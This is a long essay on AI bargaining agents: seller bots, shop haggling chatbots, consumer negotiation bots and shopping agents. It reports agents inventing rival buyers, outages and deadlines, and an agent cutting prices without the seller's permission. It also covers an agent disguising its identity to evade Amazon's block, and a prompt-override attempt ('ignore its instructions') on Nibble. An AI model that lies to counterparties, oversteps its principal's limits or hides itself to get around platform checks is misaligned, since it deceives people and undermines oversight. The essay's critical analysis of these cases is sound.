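with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. For the guitar, the basic agent's ratio of 0.048 means a price of about 224 yuan, and the full system's 0.154 means about 232. The ratio clearly rises with the seller's gain, but Kong and colleagues write that a higher ratio means that the buyer gains more. This is probably a slip, since they treat a higher ratio as an improvement and want the agent to get high prices.

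Even when read correctly, the ratio doesn't show how a deal divides the surplus, because it leaves out the most the buyer would have paid. At a price of 232 yuan, the seller gains 12 yuan. That is 20% of the surplus if the buyer would have paid up to 280 yuan, and 40% if the buyer would have paid only up to 250.

The full system could leave buyers as a group better or worse off than the basic agent. Kong and colleagues don't specify whether the ratio covers only completed sales, but suppose it does, and that the averages apply to 100 conversations about guitars like this one. The basic agent makes 55 sales at 224 yuan and the full system makes 69 at 232. If every buyer would pay up to 280, buyers' total gain rises from 3,080 yuan to 3,312, because more of them get a guitar. If every buyer would pay only up to 250, the total falls from 1,430 to 1,242. Sellers gain in both cases.

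Three human annotators compared the replies in 100 conversations for persuasiveness, coherence, naturalness and overall quality. They found FishBargain more persuasive than the basic agent 98% of the time, though inventing a rival buyer could have raised that score. Kong and colleagues didn't measure buyers' welfare or whether the agent's claims were true. The ethics section covers the annotators' consent and data handling but doesn't mention whether buyers knew they were bargaining with a program.

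The argument for the agent is that human sellers reply late or haggle badly, but the table doesn't include any human sellers. Kong and colleagues also give no sales figures for the thousands of sellers who tried FishBargain, and don't say whether the buyers in the scored conversations were people or simulations.

### Working out what the buyer wants

In a later project, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong et al., 2025), Alibaba researchers and their interns tested how well a seller's agent understands buyers. They compiled a list of intents from 10,000 real marketplace conversations, then had an LLM write buyers' messages to match chosen intents, for 3,014 tasks based on 9,892 products. At each turn, the model under test read the conversation and picked the buyer's intents from 20 options.

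Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had the best F1 score, 55%, in three-turn conversations, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 52%. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the true intents that it found. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Accuracy was 83% to 87% on clearly defined requests, such as asking whether an item was authentic, but only 16% on inappropriate requests that the agent should ignore.

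This ability would mostly help buyers, since an agent that recognises a question about authenticity can answer it. But the agent could also learn that a buyer needs the guitar for a concert on Saturday and would pay more. Most people in Kahneman and colleagues' survey objected to a landlord who used information about a tenant to charge more. Wang and colleagues score only whether the agent understands the buyer, not whether its reply is honest or takes advantage of what it has learned.

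### Checking with the seller first

Meta's researchers designed a more cautious assistant for Facebook Marketplace. *FaMA* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that creates and renews listings, searches for goods and replies to many enquiries at once. The agent has no tool for bargaining over prices. Before each action, it shows the user the proposed step and waits for approval. It completed 98% of its tasks in tests where an LLM played the user. The researchers also timed themselves replying to five enquiries, which took 25 seconds with the assistant and 50 without it.

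If FishBargain worked this way, the guitar seller would see the line about the rival buyer before it went out. An honest seller would delete it, but another might send it. Messages would also wait for approval while the seller is at work, which would bring back the delay the agent was meant to remove. As a compromise, the seller could approve a list of facts once, when listing the item. The agent could then bargain alone but mention only the defects, extras and deadlines on that list.

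### What Xianyu offers in 2026

Xianyu announced a tool with automatic replies and price adjustments in 2024 (China Daily, 2024). 读佳's *闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”，丁健的AI版图复现* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, relays a newspaper report that Xianyu's AI cut prices without permission, invented product details, was rude to customers and made false promises. An unauthorised price cut harms the seller, who is the agent's own principal. If the AI sells the guitar for 200 yuan, the seller is 20 yuan worse off than with no deal.

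In June 2026 Xianyu was testing two free assistants with some of its users, according to 读佳. The buyer's assistant can ask sellers about an item's condition, its repairs and how much room there is to bargain. The seller's assistant drafts listings, suggests prices and answers common questions around the clock. The article doesn't list bargaining among the seller's assistant's functions, so this assistant may do less than FishBargain did.

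The two assistants could put Alibaba on both sides of the same bargain. Buyers can give their assistant a price range, and sellers using an agent like FishBargain would give it a minimum price. Alibaba might then know roughly how large the surplus was, and could use this to suggest a price in the middle or to favour whichever side earned it more money.

Xianyu credits AI with much of its recent growth and says orders in the second quarter of 2026 rose 29% from a year earlier, according to IT之家's *闲鱼：2026年第二季度日活增加23%、订单增加29%，AI成核心增长动力* (2026). That figure covers the whole platform and doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

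Buyers on other Chinese shopping platforms already complain about bots that pose as people. 每日经济新闻's *59.9元/斤的螃蟹买2斤少给1斤，AI客服：退款10元* (2026) describes a customer who received only half of a crab order, a shortfall worth about 60 yuan. The shop's AI offered a 10 yuan refund, and when the customer asked for a human, the reply came from what turned out to be another bot. A buyer on Xianyu has even more reason to assume that a person is replying, because the seller is supposed to be a private individual.

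Alibaba doesn't decide how every agent on Xianyu behaves, because users can install their own. DEV.co's *XianyuAutoAgent* describes a free program that answers messages and negotiates prices for a seller, and more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred it. Buyers have similar tools. A security review on ClawHub's *闲鱼全自动砍价助手* page flagged one because it can message sellers automatically and its approval rules are inconsistent.

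## Shop chatbots that haggle with customers

Nibble is a chatbot that lets customers haggle with online shops. Like FishBargain, it bargains for the seller, but the seller is usually a business with thousands of customers, so researchers can compare what different people pay for the same thing. The British company of the same name takes 2% of each sale and had more than 200 sellers as clients by July 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate*). The online fashion retailer Asos started using it that August for its River Island stock (Mintel, 2024, *Asos introduces AI chatbot for shoppers to haggle prices*). Rosie Bailey, Nibble's chief executive, told MediaCat that it had handled over a million negotiations.

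### From the button to the discount code

At Industry West, an American furniture shop, most product pages have a "Negotiate Price" button under the "Add to Cart" button. According to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, the customer types an offer, and the chatbot replies with counteroffers and selling points such as the materials and the warranty. It may tease someone who offers $250 for a $500 chair. If the two sides agree, the customer gets a personal discount code that expires within 48 hours. Some shops also attach conditions, such as buying a second item or giving an email address, according to RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* (2023).

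The shop sets the largest discount for each product in advance. Customers can see the listed price, where the haggling starts, but not the discount limit. Shops can also choose who gets to haggle. The BigCommerce app listing *Nibble AI Negotiation* advertises settings that offer haggling only to favoured groups such as VIPs, or that open the chat when a shopper lingers, returns to a page or seems about to leave. Two customers can therefore face different prices before either starts haggling.

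### The same mattress at different prices

In July 2024 George McGowan, a software engineer in London, used the Nibble chatbot to buy a mattress from Eve Sleep for £870, down from the listed £940. After he posted about it on X, other people tried the chatbot and compared results, and one reported getting the price down to £862. The £70 difference between what McGowan paid and the listed price matters more than the £8 difference between the two hagglers.

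Knowing a product's usual price seems to help when haggling with a chatbot. In TechRadar's *I tried to bully an AI chatbot*, several of the site's staff haggled with Nibble over a double mattress from Nectar. The writer, who tracks mattress prices for a living, got it for £490, and a teammate got £487.99. Colleagues from other teams did much worse, perhaps because they didn't know what price to aim for. Even the two experts ended up slightly above £485, the mattress's price for much of the previous year. Waiting also helped, since the chatbot lowered its opening price to £550 while the writer was away from the screen.

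Nectar customers who wanted a mattress alone had to haggle, because the fixed price applied only to the mattress with a bedding bundle. One staff member who kept making low offers received the message "Time is running out, no more playing games". This was false urgency unless the offer really was about to expire.

A customer of the fashion retailer Oh Polly haggled a dress down to £76 from a sale price of £88. Its original price was £175. RTIH's *The price isn't right* reports that her TikTok video about it drew 41,000 views, and that one commenter took the discount as proof that the original price had been too high. The article also says that price differences between customers frustrated some shoppers, but its source, a spokesperson for a payments company, gives no numbers, so the frustration may not have been widespread. It would still fit the surveys by Kahneman and colleagues, in which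 people judged a price against what they thought was the normal one.

### Should better hagglers pay less?

Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui points out that online prices were already unequal. In 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*, he complains about having to hunt for voucher codes that only some people have. A visible button at least gives everyone on the page the same chance to ask. Chatbots may also help people who would never haggle face to face. A self-described "haggling-phobe" writing in The National (*Bargaining is a ritual as old as time*, 2025) was excited to read about them.

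Skill at haggling is an odd reason for one person to pay less than another. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested LLM sellers and found that the best ones started far above cost and then lowered their price over several rounds. Buyers who resisted harder paid less, and nearly all the deals still closed. But how hard customers resist is a poor guide to what they can afford. Someone who is tired and short of time may accept £920 for a mattress that a richer, more stubborn customer gets for £862.

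The main defence of haggling is that targeted discounts reach people who wouldn't otherwise buy. As an example of when this works, suppose a mattress costs the shop £600 and 100 people look at it. Ninety would pay up to £940, and the other ten up to £880. If the shop sets one price for everyone, it makes a profit of £30,600 at £940, but only £28,000 at £880, even though all 100 people would buy. So it charges £940, and ten people go without.

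Now the shop adds a chatbot, and those ten people each haggle the price down to £870. They get a mattress, and the shop makes another £2,700 before Nibble's fee. The customers who paid £940 may resent this, but they paid no more than they would have without the chatbot.

If the other customers click the button too, each one who would have paid £940 but gets the mattress for £870 costs the shop £70. Once 39 of them get the discount, the shop is worse off than it was without the chatbot. It could respond by raising the listed price to leave room for haggling, but then the people who don't haggle would be paying for other people's discounts.

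Industry West's figures don't show which version is more accurate. Of the shoppers who start haggling, 28% reach an agreement, and 11% of those then buy. That is about 31 sales for every 1,000 conversations, but some of those customers would have bought at full price anyway. The shop could find out by hiding the button from a random half of its visitors and comparing total sales.

Many of the customers who haggled could probably have paid less without haggling. Industry West offered first-time customers 20% off for giving an email address, which was more than the average discount through Nibble. The shop's marketing chief hoped eventually to cut the first-time discount to 10% and let Nibble offer as much as 15% to 20%. A new customer who didn't want to haggle would then pay $450 for a $500 chair instead of $400, so the plan would raise prices for some customers rather than just offer a discount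 to people who wouldn't otherwise buy.

The retail analyst Sucharita Kodali, quoted by RetailWire, makes a different case for Nibble. A shop can give 20% off to one person who is ready to buy instead of 30% off to everyone. This is good for the shop's profits, but fewer people get a discount, and those who do get a smaller one. A commenter on the same article predicted that the people who hate the system will be "those people who find out they're willing to pay more than others".

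### What car dealers offered to different buyers

Haggling can also produce unequal prices even when everyone haggles equally well. The classic evidence comes from a study in which 38 trained testers bargained for 306 new cars at 153 dealerships around Chicago (Ayres and Siegelman, *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, 1995). Two testers visited each dealership separately to bargain for the same model. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a black woman or a black man.

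The testers were all about 30, with similar education, clothes and rented cars. They told the dealer they didn't need a loan, waited for an offer, and replied with a bid equal to the dealer's estimated cost. After that, some always bid halfway between the last two offers, and others raised their bids by a fixed rule. They left without buying. They didn't know the study was about discrimination.

| Tester | Dealer's average profit at first offer | At final offer | Final offer compared with white men |
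|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | – |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $92 more |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $411 more |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 more |

Only the gaps for black testers were statistically significant. Bargaining widened those gaps. Dealers gave up 45% of their initial profit when they haggled with white men but only 15% with black men. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the offer his counterpart got after bargaining for an average of 45 minutes.

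The details vary between studies. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) summarises an earlier Chicago test in which black women fared worst, with more than three times the markup of white men. The testers' scripts may differ from how real customers bargain. At least one analysis of household spending records found no racial gap in the average prices people paid for new cars.

Ayres and Siegelman looked for signs that prejudice explained the gaps. Black testers got no better offers at minority-owned dealerships, and the salesperson's race made no clear difference. Salespeople also spent more time with the other testers than with white men, which would be surprising if they disliked the other testers' company. But testers heard hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of visits, so the researchers didn't rule out prejudice.

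They thought dealers were more likely using race and sex to guess reservation prices. Salespeople call working out how much a customer will pay "qualifying the buyer." The other testers were more than 2.5 times as likely as white men to be asked how they had got to the dealership, a clue to whether they could easily visit another one. Dealers also opened at the full sticker price with 29% of the other testers, compared with 9% of the white men. In a consumer survey from the period, 61% of black respondents believed that sticker prices were not negotiable, compared with 31% of white respondents.

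A dealer can profit from charging a group more even if its members are willing to pay less on average. Suppose there are two groups of 100 buyers. Everyone in the first would pay up to $1,000 above the dealer's cost. In the second, 30 people would pay up to $2,500 above cost and 70 would pay only $300, an average of $960. If the dealer must set one price for each group, the most profitable markups are $1,000 for the first and $2,500 for the second. Seventy people in the second group then go without a car, and the other 30 pay $1,500 more than anyone in the first. An AI agent that learned from sales data which customers to charge more could adopt the same policy without any hostility towards them.

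### Do language models make unequal offers?

Customers' names, spelling and dialect may hint at their race, class or age, even to a chatbot that can't see them. Nobody seems to have published a Chicago-style audit of a live haggling chatbot. The closest test is a simulation in which Khaki and Choi (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, play buyers and sellers of both sexes and four racial groups. Either side made more profit when it knew the other's race and gender than when neither side knew them. Instructing the buyers to bargain in a particular character reduced the bias.

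Tests that change only a name have mostly found small average effects. Heierli and de Spindler (2026), in *The Same Email, Signed Differently*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write emails negotiating a salary, then judge each email twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The average ratings barely moved, but the recommendation on whether to proceed with the candidate changed in 16.3% of pairs. They don't report how often the recommendation changes when the same email is judged twice with the same name, so part of this may be noise. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, found statistically significant gender gaps when they asked four versions of ChatGPT to recommend an opening salary offer, but the differences between versions were larger. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias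 in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after statistical correction.

Explicit identity labels seem to matter more. *RupeeBias* (2026) gave nine models prompts that were identical except for the Indian identity they stated, and the resulting salaries, counteroffers and service prices differed by 20.2% on average. The prompts were single questions rather than negotiations, and few customers state their identity to a shop's chatbot. But a shop might pass such labels to the chatbot from its customer records.

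The best evidence on writing style concerns refunds rather than prices. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite complaints about American financial firms, each in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, class and location but kept the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what each complainant should get. Older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but the differences in how often people received money were all within half a percentage point. Style could matter more for any one complainant, because two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, though most of that variation had little to do with the writer's apparent identity.

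A shop would therefore need to check whether its chatbot charges one group more than another and whether it quotes similar customers different prices more or less at random. Both problems violate the standard of treating similar customers alike, but comparing group averages detects only the first.

Outside auditors could send a chatbot the same scripted bids under different names and in different dialects, and repeat some conversations unchanged to measure how much its offers vary by chance. The Chicago study had to send trained people to every dealership, whereas software could run thousands of conversations in days. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how researchers tested Amazon's live shopping chatbot, Rufus, without special access. They questioned it in different dialects through the ordinary mobile app, but checked its answers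 rather than its prices.

A shop can also keep the customer's wording away from the part of the system that sets the price. FishBargain already calculates its counteroffers this way, so a buyer's dialect shouldn't affect them, though it could still affect when the agent accepts a bid. Priest tried a related fix, rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut one model's education and class gaps by about 90%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system and didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

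### A more human manner

Ettedgui wants Nibble to negotiate "as close to a human as possible". A field experiment suggests that this could help a shop make deals but also make its customers harder to please. For *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (2021), Schanke, Burtch and Ray worked with an American clothing retailer that bought back used clothes. Customers described their clothes to a chatbot, received a cash offer, and printed a shipping label if they accepted. The retailer was the buyer, so a low offer was bad for the customer.

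The researchers randomly varied how human the chatbot seemed through its humour, delays before its replies, and social presence (cues that someone is there). A more human manner led to more completed transactions. It also made the amount of money offered have a larger effect on whether people accepted.

The two results are compatible. For example, 40% of customers might accept a $10 offer from a plain chatbot and 50% a $15 offer, while 38% and 60% accept the same offers from a human-like one. The human-like chatbot would then do better on average but worse when the offer is low. These figures are hypothetical, and the real human-like chatbot may have done better at every price.

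Schanke and colleagues argue that a human-like chatbot puts people in the frame of mind to judge fairness or to negotiate. A person who thinks $10 is insulting may refuse it for good, while a person who is negotiating may refuse it in the hope of $12. If people refuse low offers mainly to make the other side lose money, as Buskens and colleagues' results suggest, they may be keener to refuse them when the chatbot feels like a person. Schanke and colleagues also found signs that customers were more willing to give a human-like chatbot the personal details needed to finish the sale, which could explain part of the increase in transactions.

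Whatever the explanation, a shop that wants to offer customers the least they will accept might do better with a chatbot that feels like a vending machine, because people may then accept less. A shop that makes good offers has more reason to choose a friendly one. Telling customers outright that they are dealing with a bot is a separate choice and may have other effects.

### Customers who talk the shopkeeper down

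Customers can take advantage of an agent as well. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how one of the company's Claude models ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit, but the staff talked it into numerous discount codes. It also let people reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

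Claudius offered employees a 25% discount. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers were employees, it announced a plan to end the discounts, but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The shop bore the losses, but customers were also treated unequally, since those who accepted the quoted price paid more than colleagues who pushed for a discount.

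Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes an attempt to fix this with newer models, better tools and a second agent as Claudius's boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the boss agent tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Checklists that required Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better, and its prices became higher and more realistic.

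Staff still found ways to exploit it. Some tried to buy gold bars for less than they were worth, and one convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for its boss. Anthropic's employees were partly playing and partly testing the system, so ordinary customers might not try as hard. The models also date from 2025, so current ones may be harder to fool.

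Nibble has been harder to exploit, probably because the shop's discount limits don't depend on what the customer says. McGowan first told it to ignore its instructions and sell him the mattress for £500, and it refused. A TechRadar writer who tried the same trick with an offer of £2.50 received a reprimand.

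## Agents that bargain for a consumer

Nibble and FishBargain haggle for sellers. Consumers can use agents too, and the person on the other side may then be a company's employee. In December 2022 DoNotPay, a subscription service that helps people with consumer disputes, showed a bot haggling over an internet bill with Comcast, a large American provider. One of its engineers told the bot to lower the bill but keep the current plan. The bot worked through the automated part of Comcast's customer-service chat. When a human agent joined, the bot complained at length and got $10 a month off.

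### Invented outages

The bot's main complaint was that the service had failed twice in a month. The chat excerpt in Boing Boing's *Watch this AI negotiate a Comcast bill reduction* (2022) shows the bot writing under the engineer's name, giving the date and hours of each outage, and claiming lost wages and contracts. It gives the first outage in Pacific time and the second in Eastern time, though both supposedly affected the same customer. Gizmodo reports that the bot also brought up earlier lawsuits against Comcast and threatened legal action.

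These complaints were untrue. Joshua Browder, DoNotPay's founder, tweeted that the AI had "just exaggerated" the outages, much as a customer would. But in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Negotiate Comcast Bills Down For You*, he says nobody had told the bot about any outages and "it made it up". Like FishBargain when it creates urgency, the bot lacked the facts it needed, because it had to argue for a discount but had no information about whether the customer had anything to complain about.

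Browder told Vice that the public version would still be aggressive and threaten to leave, but wouldn't make things up. A threat to leave is also untrue if the customer intends to stay, so the bot would also have to ask whether the customer is willing to leave. An older bot from the startup Trim had less freedom to improvise. It chatted with Comcast's representatives using arguments and responses that Trim had programmed (Fortune, 2016).

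It isn't clear that the lies about outages led to the discount. If Comcast gave $10 off to anyone who threatened to leave, the lies made no difference. DoNotPay could have tested this by running the same chat without them. Browder thought a bot had handled at least half of Comcast's side of the conversation, and at one point the two programs got stuck thanking each other.

### What the FTC did and did not punish

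The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later took action against DoNotPay over what the company told its own customers, not what its bot told Comcast. According to the formal complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked like a human lawyer. It also claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and it advertised some features that weren't available.

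In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the restriction also applies to claims that a product works like "any other type of professional". DoNotPay would therefore need evidence to advertise that a bot haggles like a professional negotiator, but the order does not cover what such a bot may say to a call-centre worker.

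According to the complaint, a DoNotPay subscription cost $36 every two months, or $216 a year, at the relevant times. The Comcast discount was worth $120 a year, so someone who subscribed only for that would have lost $96. An agent that tells its user about the savings but not the net result is misleading the person it represents.

### Which agents haggle in 2026

Meta, OpenAI and other companies were rolling out shopping agents in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026). These agents shop online on a consumer's instructions, which doesn't necessarily involve haggling. If a shop lists headphones at $200 and the user wants to pay $160, a price tracker waits for the listed price to fall, whereas a haggling agent asks the shop to accept $160. The Marketplace article doesn't mention haggling.

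Some of these agents could probably haggle if a shop allowed it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent built into a web browser uses the same links, buttons and forms as its user. Such an agent could presumably click "Negotiate Price" on Industry West's website and bargain with Nibble, but it couldn't bargain on a site with only a checkout button.

It is unclear which bill-negotiating and car-buying services still operate in late 2026, or how many of them use software to do the haggling. A good car-buying agent could help customers a lot, especially black customers, since dealers in Ayres and Siegelman's study offered black testers much higher prices. An agent that wrote to dealers in the same words for every client would hide the client's appearance and voice, but this would help only if the agent didn't otherwise reveal how much the client would pay.

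### Reading a buyer's limit from the conversation

A buyer's agent can reveal a lot about the buyer without stating a budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for wireless headphones while another acted as the sales assistant. The shop had five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The researchers told the seller's agent to answer honestly, to offer up to 10% off if asked, and not to bring up budgets. After at most four turns each, a third AI agent read the transcript and estimated the buyer's reservation price. It didn't have the shop's price list, but it could see any prices mentioned in the conversation.

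Half of the buyer's agents received a description of a consumer but no budget. The researchers wrote six descriptions, from a graduate student to a serious audiophile, and privately assigned each one a maximum price. The other agents received only the maximum price, with strict instructions to keep it confidential. Each of the 12 versions ran 60 times. The table shows the average estimates.

| Consumer described | Assigned maximum | Estimate when the agent had the description | Same conversations, prices removed | Estimate when the agent had a secret budget instead |
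|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | $50 | $88 | $161 | $111 |
| Graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $211 | $155 |
| Marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $310 | $185 |
| Travelling consultant | $200 | $260 | $440 | $185 |
| Music enthusiast | $300 | $377 | $775 | $211 |
| Audiophile | $500 | $510 | $1,390 | $222 |

Every extra $100 in the assigned maximum raised the estimate by about $100 with a description, but by only $21 with a secret budget. When the researchers deleted prices and common budget phrases from the described buyers' transcripts, the estimates became far too high, and only 9 of 360 were within 25% of the maximum. But the average estimates still ranked all six consumers correctly. A seller already knows its own prices, so it may need only the ranking.

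If a seller asked each buyer for 30% less than the average estimate, the audiophile whose agent had the description would pay $357, while one whose agent had only a secret budget of $500 would pay $155. Secrecy would save the audiophile $202. But secrecy would hurt a buyer with a $100 limit, because the seller would ask for about $109 instead of $73 and the sale would fall through. Leaking a reservation price can help people who can't afford much, just as a targeted discount can.

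Some of the descriptions made the answer almost obvious. The student had "a very tight budget", and for the audiophile price was "a secondary concern". Alavi and Nozari therefore rewrote all six without any financial words. The estimates still rose by $85 for every $100, though the student's was now higher than that of the consumer in the $100 group. In another test, they kept the original descriptions but had another AI agent delete clues to the buyer's identity from the transcripts. The estimates then rose by $93 per $100. The student's agent had questioned whether a $40 upgrade was worth it, while the audiophile's had asked about technical details and hadn't objected to a $399.99 price. The deletion was incomplete, since one edited opening line still included a request for something "reasonably priced".

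### Why "keep it confidential" may not be enough

An instruction to keep a budget secret stops an agent from stating the number, but the agent can still shop the way a person with that budget would, and that reveals the budget. Alavi and Nozari call this behaviour role coherence. An agent that knows its user is a student on a tight budget will hesitate over $40, and it would represent the student less well if it didn't.

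They conclude that no instruction can stop this leak, which is more than their experiment supports. They didn't test an agent that had a description of its user and was also told to hide how much the user would pay, for example by asking the same questions about every model and never reacting to a price. Such an instruction might work reasonably well. The secret-budget agents leaked less, but they also had no description to act out, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of knowing nothing about the user.

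The study may also overstate what a shop could do with the leak. The reader saw the whole conversation, including any decision to buy, whereas a seller has to quote a price before the buyer decides. The researchers assigned the maximums, which were not the limits of real people. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, and it may be unusually good at interpreting its own output. All six average estimates for the described buyers were above the assigned maximum, so a seller who charged exactly those amounts would have lost every sale.

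One printed conversation suggests that an agent with no firm limit may let a salesperson talk it into spending more, whether or not anyone estimates what its user would pay. The student's assigned limit was $50. The student's agent first favors the $49.99 pair, then asks about comfort. When the seller says that the more expensive models are better for long sessions, the agent starts to consider spending another $40.

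Alavi and Nozari suggest three untested defences. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request, so that the seller hears about a 30-hour battery and comfortable ear pads but not about a student. The agent could present a different kind of shopper in each session. Or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. Each would make the agent's help less personal. A simpler precaution would be to give the agent a firm limit and have a separate program calculate its bids, as FishBargain does for sellers, though the agent's questions could still reveal something about the buyer.

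### Amazon, Perplexity and agents in disguise

A shop can also refuse to deal with a customer's agent. Amazon has been trying to keep out Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can shop on Amazon using the customer's account, and the dispute is partly about whether Comet has to identify itself.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In August 2025 Amazon found that Comet's agent was identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to label the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon says it needs to recognise agents so that it can monitor them, protect customers' data and stop agents from making shopping worse. It complains, for instance, that Comet may not choose the best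 price and doesn't let customers add items to an existing delivery.

Perplexity has argued that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). It also says that Amazon is trying to suppress a competitor that threatens Amazon's income from advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Both companies may be right about each other's motives. An agent that ignores adverts costs Amazon money, but a badly designed one could buy the wrong thing or expose a customer's password.

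Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer-crime laws. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of customers' Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in August. Rijo (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and using the assistant as a tool.

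The decision doesn't mean that agents may shop without identifying themselves. The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in those laws, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which, according to Kaba, require agents to identify themselves. A customer whose agent doesn't do so might therefore break an agreement with Amazon. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who runs the blog, asks whether Amazon could take legal action against its own customers.

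In September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that later that month Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and took Perplexity back to court, accusing Perplexity of telling the judges something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon may not want to keep agents out forever. Retail Dive quotes the company as saying it expects to find ways to partner with them, though it complains that they often get prices and delivery estimates wrong.

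Requiring agents to identify themselves seems reasonable if the shop then treats their users fairly. An agent could disclose that it is a program shopping for a customer without revealing anything else about them. But a shop that can recognise agents can also exclude the ones that get good deals. Amazon compares Comet to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker for a shop that uses its own bargaining agent. If a mattress company makes customers haggle with its chatbot but bans them from using their own, only the company benefits from an agent's patience and knowledge of prices.

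### Does a call-centre worker deserve the same honesty?

Most people would object if Comcast's bot invented a rival customer or a deadline. They might not object if a customer's bot invented an outage, and there is a case for treating the two differently. Comcast has far more money and knows much more about the bargain, including which discounts its staff may offer. It can also check its records for outages much more easily than a customer can check its claims. The $10 comes from the company, not the worker. Customers already exaggerate on the phone, so forbidding their bots to do the same could leave honest or timid people worse off than good liars.

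The first argument for equal honesty concerns the human worker who has to respond to a made-up story about lost wages and a threat to sue. If the worker believes the story, the bot has deceived them, however rich their employer is. The lie may also hurt other customers. Suppose 100 customers a month have real outages and Comcast gives each of them $10 without asking for proof. If bots invent outages for another 900, the cost rises from $1,000 to $10,000, and Comcast has a good reason to demand evidence or end the credit. One customer who exaggerates has little effect on that policy, but a popular app could produce enough false claims to change it for everyone.

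An agent that lies also puts its customer at risk. DoNotPay's bot lied to Comcast in the engineer's name, and Comcast would probably attribute the lie to the engineer, who hadn't supplied it.

The difference in power is a better argument for letting the customer's agent keep quiet than for letting it lie. A company should volunteer facts that only it knows and that matter to the customer, such as a fee that starts next year. The customer's agent shouldn't have to volunteer that its user would stay at full price, since Comcast could then refuse any discount. But neither agent needs to invent facts to bargain. Before opening the chat, DoNotPay's bot could have asked the engineer whether there had been any outages and whether a higher bill would be a reason to leave. If the answer to both was no, it could still have asked for a lower price.

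## Anthropic's Project Deal: worse deals that people did not notice

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings for them, bargaining only with other agents. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that employees represented by a weaker model got worse prices than those with a stronger one, but rated their deals as no less fair. If this holds more widely, a company can't show that its agent is fair by pointing to satisfied customers or, as Walmart and Pactum do, to satisfied suppliers.

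### Four markets in one office

The 69 participants were volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's written instructions.

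The agents traded on Slack, the office's messaging platform. Software called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, and no human approved a deal before it became final. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

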